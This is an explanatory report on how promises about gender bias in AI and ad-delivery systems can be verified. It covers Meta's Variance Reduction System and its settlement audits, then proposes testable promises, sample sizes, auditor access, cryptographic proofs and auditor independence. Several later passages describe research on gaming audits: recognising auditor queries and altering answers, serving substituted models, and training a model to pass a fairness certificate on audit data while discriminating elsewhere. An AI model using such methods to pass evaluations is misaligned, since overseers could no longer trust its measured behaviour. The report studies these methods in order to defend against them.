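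The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. A court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's web page on the case, Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Act. It also stopped using a tool that found audiences for housing ads that resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

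### How the Variance Reduction System corrects the skew

The system compares women's share of this advert's views with women's share of all the advert views, from any advertiser, that the eligible users received over the previous 30 days.

Variance by sex = ½ × (|eligible share of women − actual share of women| + |eligible share of men − actual share of men|)

If women account for 50% of the eligible audience's views and 60% of this advert's views, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%), or 10%. Meta uses the gender that users report and excludes views by people whose gender it does not know.

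This baseline is the gender split of views in the advertiser's eligible audience, not an equal split or the makeup of the whole population, so the system corrects only the skew that Meta's delivery adds. If women account for 70% of the eligible audience's views, an advert with 70% of its views going to women has a variance of zero.

Once enough people have seen an advert, the system measures the variance and begins to adjust the bids. A machine learning model receives the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the next potential viewer, but not that person's sex. It raises or lowers the bid, whichever is more likely to bring the two shares closer. In the landlord's case, a 30% increase for a male viewer would raise the advert's value from $0.20 to $0.26, enough to beat the rival.

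### The numerical targets and the company that verified them

The settlement required Meta to keep a set share of its housing adverts within variance limits of 5% and 10%. The Justice Department's letter to the court, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), sets out targets that rose in three stages. The last column of the table comes from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the consultancy that checked Meta's compliance.

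| Views per advert | Limit on variance by sex | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 | 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| At least 300 | 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 | 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |

(The percentages are shares of housing adverts within the limit.)

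The settlement defines the measure, baseline, tolerance, share of adverts that must comply and deadline. Neither Adobe nor Google has published anything this precise about gender. However, the settlement still allows about one in twelve of the larger adverts to exceed the 10% limit by any amount. The final targets for race were lower, at 81.0% and 61.0% of the larger adverts.

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the verifier and paid it, and the Justice Department had to consent. This made the arrangement close to a commissioned audit, although the parties had fixed the test in advance and a court could settle disputes over information. The Justice Department published five of Guidehouse's reports between June 2023 and October 2024. Meta passed each time, including in the last four months of 2023, when Guidehouse first applied the final targets.

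Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each housing advert from totals that Meta supplied. For the period in the table, its results differed from Meta's by 0.0% on every target. It could not get data on individual users, so it created artificial data to check how Meta sampled its audiences and calculated the results. It also made six observations about possible errors. One was that the calculation leaves out some views, for instance when Meta doesn't know the user's sex. Guidehouse concluded that the problems it found in Meta's real data, even taken together, were too small to have changed the result.

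Imana and colleagues object that Guidehouse ran no test adverts, so it had little means of checking the totals. If Meta had miscounted the women who saw an advert, Guidehouse could have reached the same figures as Meta and still been wrong. The perfect match is therefore better evidence that the arithmetic was correct than that the data were, although there is no evidence that Meta miscounted.

### What researchers found when they ran their own adverts

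Imana and colleagues ran tests without Meta's help, using six adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran each advert with the system on and with it off, turning it on by labelling the advert as housing, which Meta's software accepted. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, and its audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of men and women, and of Black and white people. They ran each on/off comparison three times for sex and three times for race, making 36 pairs.

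The system clearly worked for race, reducing variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs. The result for sex is less informative because there was little skew to correct, even in adverts for golf and hair products. With the system off, variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the corrected adverts. This estimate could make the corrected adverts look closer to the true baseline than they were. The drop in variance for race is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

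With the system on, adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more for every thousand people reached. In all three tests of the hair product advert by sex, fewer men and fewer women saw it. The researchers call this "leveling down", meaning that the groups become more equal because the better-served group loses out, without any gain for the other. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), published by the civil rights organisation Upturn, criticises the system for the same risk, among other things. Ebadolahi recommends asking users which adverts about economic opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on Meta's predictions of relevance.

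The higher cost can be avoided without giving up fairness. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that splits an advert's budget, and it reached more people in every group at lower cost than Meta's system did.

They also found weaknesses in the targets. The settlement counts views, not people, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced. It also gives equal weight to every advert above the minimum size. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. If housing adverts vary in size as much, Meta could in theory meet its 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers do not show that Meta did this.

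The most important gap for gender is in job adverts. A Meta vice-president reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) that the company extended the system to US job and credit adverts in October 2023. The settlement didn't require this, so no verifier checked it against a target. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advert as a job or credit advert, 55% to 60% of its viewers were Black, compared with 43% to 44% under the housing label and 60% to 65% with no label. The voluntary version therefore changed the audience much less than the compulsory one. This test measured only race, and none of the six adverts was for an actual job, so it does not show how well Meta balances men and women in the audience for a vacancy.

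### What happened after June 2026

The settlement expired on 27 June 2026. Meta is still subject to the Fair Housing Act, but it no longer has to meet the settlement's targets or pay for a verifier.

Public reporting appears to have stopped well before that. The last published results cover the period to August 2024, leaving 22 months of the settlement without any. The Justice Department's web page for this information, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025), was unchanged from January 2025 when a copy was made a year later. Meta promised in December 2023 to post the reports "on an ongoing basis", but by July 2026 it had not updated that announcement again. Guidehouse may have continued to report privately.

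It is also unclear whether Meta still runs the system. According to Meta's *Introducing Graph API v26 and Marketing API v26* (2026), published a month after the settlement expired, housing, job and finance adverts still had their own targeting rules. In June 2026, Meta was still setting the audience for these adverts to "all genders", whatever the advertiser chose. These rules limit advertisers' choices, whereas the Justice Department's case was about the skew that Meta's software can add afterwards.

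### The Dutch and French decisions on job adverts

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had discriminated by sex in how it showed job adverts to Facebook users in the Netherlands. France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion in October. Both cases relied on tests by Global Witness, a campaign group that had worked with women's rights organisations on the complaints.

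Global Witness bought adverts for different kinds of job without asking Facebook to favour either sex. Facebook showed the adverts for mechanics mostly to men, and those for jobs such as receptionist or preschool teacher mostly to women. The adverts linked to real vacancies, so they are more direct evidence about employment than a test that advertises a hair product. The tests can't fully separate the effect of the software's predictions from other influences, such as how much rival advertisers were paying to reach women that day. But an equality body can find indirect discrimination from a practice's effect on one sex, without proof that the company intended it.

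The French body classed the practice as indirect discrimination and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options. Neither body's decision is binding like a court judgment, but a complainant can use one as evidence in court.

By the end of October 2023, Meta had already launched, or was about to launch, a tool meant for this problem, the Variance Reduction System, for job adverts in the US and Canada. Its announcement does not mention any European country. Meta did bar advertisers in some European countries from targeting job adverts by gender, but that is not enough, because the skew in the Global Witness tests appeared when the advertiser had not targeted either sex.

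### The change in US federal policy

In 2025, the US government became less willing to bring cases like the one against Meta. In April, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing "disparate impact" rules, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even unintended ones. The Justice Department's case against Meta had relied partly on this idea.

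According to the order, disparate-impact rules push employers to consider race and sex to avoid being sued. On this view, an employer that adjusts its hiring software to raise women's selection rate is treating applicants as members of a group when it should judge them on merit. The order cannot repeal a law passed by Congress, so workers can still bring disparate-impact employment claims themselves.

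Critics reply that software can disadvantage women without anyone intending it. If a hiring program marks applicants down for career breaks, a rejected woman may be able to show the effect on women but has little chance of proving that the employer meant to exclude them. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026), a US civil rights group, lists weaker protection from "unfair algorithms" among the harms it attributes to the administration.

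The government also wanted lighter regulation of AI companies. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the FTC to review investigations and past orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) identifies the withdrawal of the Rytr order as the FTC's first action under that instruction.

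An executive order on "woke AI", also from July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, including about history, and ideologically neutral. Its stated reason is that developers had sacrificed accuracy for diversity. It cites an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the American founders, a description that fits Google's Gemini in February 2024.

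A company could comply with this order and still measure gender bias, since counting the women in a set of pictures is not an ideological judgement. Correcting the bias is more difficult. If a generator draws nearly every doctor as a man and its developer adds instructions to show more women, the developer might see this as repairing a skew in the training data, while a government buyer might see it as imposing a political view. Critics worry that companies will avoid this dispute by doing less about bias. The order covers language models, so it is more likely to affect Gemini than a stand-alone image generator such as Firefly.

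Little public evidence shows how these policies have affected companies' work on gender bias. Google removed the word "gender" from its AI principles in February 2025, before either order was issued, so neither order can have directly caused the change. Google's 2026 progress report does not mention bias, but the company has not linked the omission to federal policy. The clearest documented effects are on the government's own enforcement, including the plan to rescind the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule.

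### No comparable finding on Google or Adobe

The "woke AI" order appears to be the closest a public authority has come to a finding about gender in a Google or Adobe product. It is a political document that describes a fault Google had already admitted. Nobody tested Gemini for the order, and Google had no hearing at which to respond.

The absence of a finding by a public authority is weak evidence that a product is fair. IntelliVision had made an absolute claim that public test results contradicted. The Meta case came from an investigation by the US housing department, and the European decisions followed complaints backed by tests. Google and Adobe, by contrast, have made no absolute claim about gender, and discrimination law applies less easily to a skewed set of pictures than to a job advert that women never see.

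## What it would take to verify a promise about gender bias

A company that wanted people to believe its promise about gender bias would have to state a result its product could fail to achieve, give an auditor enough access to check, and give up control over what the auditor publishes. Most of this is possible today for an image generator, but it is harder for software that screens job applicants or summarises care records.

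### Writing a promise that could fail

Take an invented image generator called Brightbrush. Its maker says, "We work hard to reduce gender bias in Brightbrush," and no set of pictures could prove that false. A testable version might read:

"From 1 March 2027, when users in Germany, India or the United States ask Brightbrush 3.1 for a picture of one person in any of 40 listed jobs, without naming a gender, the share of pictures showing a woman will be within 10 percentage points of women's share of that job in the country's official 2025 statistics. This promise holds until we withdraw version 3.1."

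| Part of the promise | Brightbrush's wording | Excuse it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | Brightbrush 3.1, on its default settings | "You tested an old version" |
| Prompts | One person in any of 40 listed jobs, no gender named | "Nobody asks for that" |
| Regions | Germany, India and the United States | "Our customers elsewhere see something different" |
| Measure | Share of pictures in which the person appears to be a woman | "Our pictures are diverse in other ways" |
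| Baseline | Women's share of that job in that country in 2025 | "The pictures reflect society" |
| Tolerance | 10 percentage points either way | "The difference is too small to matter" |
| Date | From 1 March 2027 until the company withdraws the version | "We have fixed that since" |

The company should publish the list of jobs but leave the exact wording of the prompts to the auditor. Small changes in wording can greatly change the results, as the hospital portraits showed, so a company that knew the wording could tune its product to those few prompts.

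The tolerance can also let a generator leave women out of a job entirely. If women make up 4% of a country's car mechanics, a generator that never draws a female mechanic is only 4 points off and passes. A company could avoid this by adding a minimum, such as requiring that at least one in 50 pictures of each job show a woman.

### How many pictures the auditor needs

The earlier formula for the margin of error, turned round, gives the number of pictures the auditor needs:

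Pictures needed = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

The margin of error is widest when p, the share of women, is 0.5. In that case, the formula gives about 1,067 pictures per prompt for a margin of 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. With 100 pictures, the margin is roughly 10 points, as wide as Brightbrush's whole tolerance.

The number of pictures an auditor checks can decide the verdict. About 87% of US registered nurses are women, so Brightbrush promises that between 77% and 97% of its pictures of nurses will show women. If an auditor checks 100 pictures and finds 74%, the true figure could be from about 65% to 83%, and the auditor can't say whether the company broke its promise. If the auditor finds 74% in 1,067 pictures, the range is 71.4% to 76.6%, and the company has missed its target.

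This margin covers chance variation only for the phrasings the auditor used. Adding pictures for "a photo of a nurse" gives no information about the results for "a portrait of a nurse", so the auditor should spread the 1,067 pictures over several phrasings and report the results for each phrasing.

Mistakes in sorting the pictures are a separate problem. Suppose the auditor's software labels 8% of women as men and 2% of men as women:

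Measured share = true share × 0.92 + (1 − true share) × 0.02

When half the pictures show women, the software reports 47%, and when 87% do, it reports about 80%. At a true share of 20%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out. Collecting more pictures does not reduce this error. The auditor can correct for it by having people label a random sample by hand, but the sample must be large. Gupta and Brown's check found two mistakes in 50 labels, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

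Testing many prompts at once raises the risk of false alarms. Brightbrush's promise covers 120 combinations of job and country. If each test had a 5% chance of wrongly failing the generator, the auditor should expect about six false failures. To correct for this, the auditor could divide the 5% among the 120 tests, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 3.5. The margin for 1,067 pictures then grows from 3 points to 5.4, and reducing it to 3 points again requires about 3,460 pictures per combination. Alternatively, the company could promise that a set share of the combinations will fall within the tolerance, as Meta had to do for its housing adverts. Either way, the auditor should publish all 120 results, so that the company can't quote only the best ones.

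### What each kind of access can establish

An ordinary customer account is almost enough to check the Brightbrush promise. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that an informative audit requires at least "black-box" access, in which the auditor sees only a system's outputs, because the results then come from the system itself rather than a description of it.

Testing only a system's outputs is often not enough, though. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot study a product's filters separately from the model underneath. A system may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer that knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to suit them. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI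 Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

Google's argument is reasonable for a count of pictures, since source code would be a poor substitute for looking at them. But it is much less persuasive for claims about what the company did before launch.

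| Access | What the auditor can establish about Brightbrush | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The share of women in the pictures that test accounts received | Why the share is what it is, and whether other customers get the same |
| Deployed configuration and filters | Which layers change the prompts or block pictures, and what targets they apply in each country | Whether the company tested the result before launch |
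| Internal test records | Whether staff ran the promised tests, what they found and who approved the launch | Whether the tests were any good, unless the auditor repeats some |
| Training data | How often pictures captioned "surgeon" show a woman | What the finished product draws |

Suppose women appear in 48% of Brightbrush's pictures of surgeons, but in only 6% when the auditor switches off the layer that rewrites prompts. A public test would show only the 48%, but a business customer whose software bypassed the layer would get pictures in which close to 6% of surgeons were women.

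Internal records may be sparse. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry. If a company says it tests every release for gender bias but cannot produce the results for one of them, the missing results are evidence against the claim.

### How far the proposal for frontier AI audits applies to bias

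Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for giving auditors this kind of access. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of companies that build the most capable AI systems.

At the lowest level, auditors test one system for a few weeks and take most of the company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that this would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, which takes months and costs $1 million or more, auditors also interview staff, repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and check that the audited model is the one customers use. The upper two levels are meant to detect deliberate deception. They could cost several million dollars a year, and Brundage and colleagues did not consider them feasible in January 2026.

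Bias is not among the plan's four categories of risk, which are deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. A skewed set of pictures might count as unintended behaviour, but the plan limits that category to behaviour that could plausibly cause large-scale harm. The plan also covers only general-purpose systems within about a year of the state of the art. That would include Google, but probably not a specialised image generator such as Firefly.

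Brundage and colleagues' methods apply to bias better than their list of risks does. Repeating a sample of a company's internal tests would be a good check on its claim to test for gender bias, because it could expose cherry-picked results. They also warn against auditing a company's best-behaved system and treating it as typical. If Brightbrush's maker offered a cheaper, faster version alongside 3.1, an audit of 3.1 would not cover it.

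A bias audit can also be simpler and more open. Much of the plan's secrecy protects information that could help someone build a weapon or steal a model, but the share of women in pictures of surgeons is safe to publish.

### When the auditor gets a different system from the customers

A company could pass an audit by giving the auditor better answers than it gives everyone else. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study this manipulation in systems that make yes-or-no decisions. In their model, the company recognises the auditor's queries, works out its normal answers, and changes as few of them as it can to make the results equal for the two groups.

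An auditor can try to catch a company that changes its answers to look fair by testing it on cases whose correct answers the auditor knows. The company will get more of these cases wrong, which may expose it. But Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so public test data offer no protection against a dishonest company.

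Private data make it harder for a company to hide bias, but not impossible. In experiments with photographs of celebrities, grouped by gender, and US census records, grouped by race, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of queries to as many as 5,000 moved the hidden gap towards zero on one easy task, deciding whether a person in a photograph was smiling, but some of the gap remained hidden on the other tasks.

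This defence does not work for Brightbrush, because there is no correct gender for "a doctor". The auditor's best protection is to look like a customer. It could request 1,067 pictures through the official audit channel and another 1,067 through ordinary accounts that the company can't link to the audit. If the share of women differed between the two sets by more than about 4 percentage points, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

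Customers may also get a different model even if no one intends to fool an auditor. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might serve a smaller, compressed or altered model under the advertised name, perhaps to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for such substitutions in language models, which checks whether individual responses look unusual for the advertised model. Across 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider sent one request in ten to a substitute, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. The test works on text, so an auditor of an image generator would need a different one.

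Another weakness of hiring software audits is that the employer or vendor often supplies the data. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company can pick a sample of its records that looks representative and passes a fairness test even though the full data fail it. Statistical checks catch only some of these samples. The paper recommends that auditors choose the sample themselves, or at least keep the right to see the full data or ask for more.

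Several auditors could also pool their evidence. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which hospitals, employers or campaign groups each query a language model with their own confidential records and share only four numbers. For gender, these would be how many women and how many men they asked about, and how many of each got a favourable answer. Adding up the counts gives the same result as one auditor holding all the records.

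A dishonest auditor can invent its counts. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make a 23-point gap between religious groups look acceptable. To counter this, the researchers run the audit in rounds and give less weight to any auditor whose counts are inconsistent with its own earlier ones. With this defence, a clearly unfair model never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to judge. The method also assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the company can't recognise audit queries, although it can in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' scenario.

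### When the product changes after the audit

An honest audit can also go out of date quickly. A company can change a filter, a hidden instruction or the routing between models without changing the product's name. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers swap in weaker models when demand is high without telling anyone. They recommend that each audit list the conditions its conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse when any of them changes.

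For Brightbrush, the list would include the model, the prompt-rewriting layer, the filters and the targets for each country. The company would have to report any change to these, and the auditor could request a new batch of pictures every month in case it didn't. With 1,067 pictures a month for one job, the auditor could detect a shift of about 4 points, but smaller shifts would take longer.

### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

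Auditors can use cryptography to check a model without seeing it. In a zero-knowledge proof, a company convinces an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model. The code reveals nothing about the model but ties the company to it, because a changed model would no longer match. The company then proves that the committed model meets a fairness test. Later, it can prove that an answer given to a customer came from the same model.

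Researchers have built several such schemes, which prove different things. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proves individual fairness, meaning that the model treats similar people alike whatever their gender. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) and *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) prove that the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions stays below a limit. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers language models and lets the auditor choose the inputs.

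| Work | What the company proves | What the proof assumes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | The decision about one person would not change unfairly with gender | A very small network of a simple type | About 4 minutes per decision for a model with 130 parameters |
| Franzese and colleagues | The gap between groups is below a limit, both in the company's test data and in customers' real queries | A model that scores people, and a record of each person's group | 0.23 seconds per customer query, plus 9.7 seconds of later checking for 42.5 million parameters |
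| Zhang and colleagues | An upper limit on the gap, calculated from the model's parameters | A yes-or-no decision, and accurate statistics about both groups | 343 seconds for 47 million parameters |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A language model reaches a stated score on the auditor's inputs | That the score is a good measure of fairness | 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters |

(Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. The costs come from different computers and are not directly comparable.)

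FairProof does not suit large models because, according to *Certified but Private* (2026), the time it needs grows exponentially with the number of artificial neurons. FairZK is fast because it avoids running the model on individual cases, but it gives the auditor only an upper limit on the gap. OATH is the closest to a real audit because it covers the decisions customers actually received. The auditor checks only a random sample of them, which Zhang and colleagues say takes 7,600 proofs instead of a million.

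Computing time was long the main obstacle to proving what large models output, but it is falling. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes, although checking the proof takes seconds at most. At that speed, a swap test on 200 CVs, which needs 400 answers, would take about 100 hours of computing even if each answer took only one pass. But their survey also lists a newer system from the company Attestable that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model at 53 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

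*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks only selected paths through the network. For one model, this cuts the company's work from 388 seconds to a few thousandths of a second, but the proof is much larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and includes some of the model's parameters.

A valid proof can still be misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company that sees the audit data in advance can train a model to pass. The company assigns favourable decisions at random to the people in the audit data, so that men and women fare equally well. It then trains the model to decide by gender for anyone who differs even slightly from those people. The company runs every step of the proof honestly, and the certificate is correct for the audit data but useless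 for everyone else. In a similar attack on accuracy, a model scored over 99% in the audit and under 30% on new cases.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. As a remedy, they propose that the auditor use fresh data, independent of both the model and its training data. The company should therefore commit to its model before the auditor reveals any test cases, and the auditor shouldn't reuse those cases if the company has learned much about them.

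The four fairness schemes above would not directly verify the Brightbrush promise. Three of them deal with decisions about people and zkLLMPoT deals with language model scores, while Brightbrush produces pictures that someone has to sort by gender. A proof would be more useful for showing that the auditor and the customers got their pictures from the same model.

### What makes an auditor independent

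Technical checks are of limited use if the company can choose a lenient auditor or suppress the report. The obvious comparison is financial auditing, which offers both good rules and examples of what can go wrong. Financial auditors have examined companies' confidential records and published opinions on them for more than a century.

The company should not choose its auditor or pay it directly. Brundage and colleagues recount that Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron before its collapse, and another $27 million for consulting. The firm had reason to keep Enron happy, and it was auditing work it had helped to design. US reforms after the scandal restricted such consulting but left auditors dependent on the companies that hired them. Brundage and colleagues suggest payment by insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator, without recommending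 one. The Gujarat trial gives some reason to prefer a common fund that assigns auditors at random.

The auditor also needs the right to publish bad results. The company should be able to correct factual errors and protect real secrets, but not delay the report or rewrite its conclusions. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should report the refusal and count it against the company, as financial auditing standards allow.

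Researchers who test a product without an invitation need protection too. The comparison between official and ordinary accounts only works if the company can't close the ordinary accounts or sue the researchers using them. Brundage and colleagues call for legal "safe harbours" for good-faith research that follows accepted practice.

Someone must also check the auditors. After Enron, the US created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of financial auditors. Its inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking, so oversight has exposed poor auditing without eliminating it. A similar body for AI could have a second auditor repeat a sample of bias tests and compare the results.

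Finally, a company that fails an audit needs to face consequences. Under New York's law on hiring software, an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software, so the audit may achieve little. If Brightbrush missed its target, its maker could be required to withdraw the claim from its advertising, tell business customers which jobs it failed on, and pay for a retest with new prompts after making changes. A precise promise also gives consumer authorities something to enforce, as IntelliVision's "zero bias" claim did.

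Even good auditors miss deliberate fraud. Financial auditors promise "reasonable assurance" that accounts are accurate, but much of the public believes they guarantee accuracy. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both had auditors and still ended in scandal. A bias auditor should therefore state whether it tried to detect deception or assumed that the company was honest.

### Objections to outside checks

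An audit that only counts pictures exposes no trade secrets. Inspecting filters or training data could, and companies may object to audits for that reason, but they already manage similar risks when they let possible buyers examine their books in clean rooms, where only a restricted team sees the confidential material. Secure computing can also help. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that lets an evaluator run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

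Cost is a weak objection to testing image generators. The Brightbrush test needs 128,040 pictures, or 1,067 for each of the 120 combinations. If each picture costs four cents, the total would be about $5,000, or about $17,000 for the stricter test with 3,460 pictures per combination. Staff time for checking labels and writing the report would probably cost more. An audit that includes interviews, records and training data is far more expensive, so a small company might reasonably limit its promise to results that outsiders can count.

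The privacy of gender data is a more serious concern, except with generated pictures, because the people in them do not exist. To compare how hiring software treats men and women, somebody has to know each applicant's gender. Sharing only totals, as Biswas and colleagues propose, protects most people but is less safe for small groups, because a total of one can identify a person. OATH keeps individual queries hidden from the auditor, but the company still has to hold each person's gender. Applicants who don't trust the company with that information may refuse to give it, and missing answers already weaken New York's audits.

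Brightbrush declared its target in advance, as Nizam and Davis recommend, so an auditor can check the promise even while people disagree about the right baseline. Without extra work, the auditor can also report the distance from an equal split, so that readers who prefer that baseline can judge the result themselves.

The strongest reason for caution is that a weak audit may be worse than none, because it gives a company credibility it has not earned. Luck and colleagues warn that certificates can create a false sense of security, and a mathematical proof is likely to impress people who can't judge its assumptions. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods, since readers can't interpret the results otherwise. Disclosure would help journalists, regulators and business customers, but few people who see "independently audited" in an advertisement will look up the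 sample size. The auditor's contract could bar the company from advertising the audit without stating the tested version, the date and the jobs that failed.
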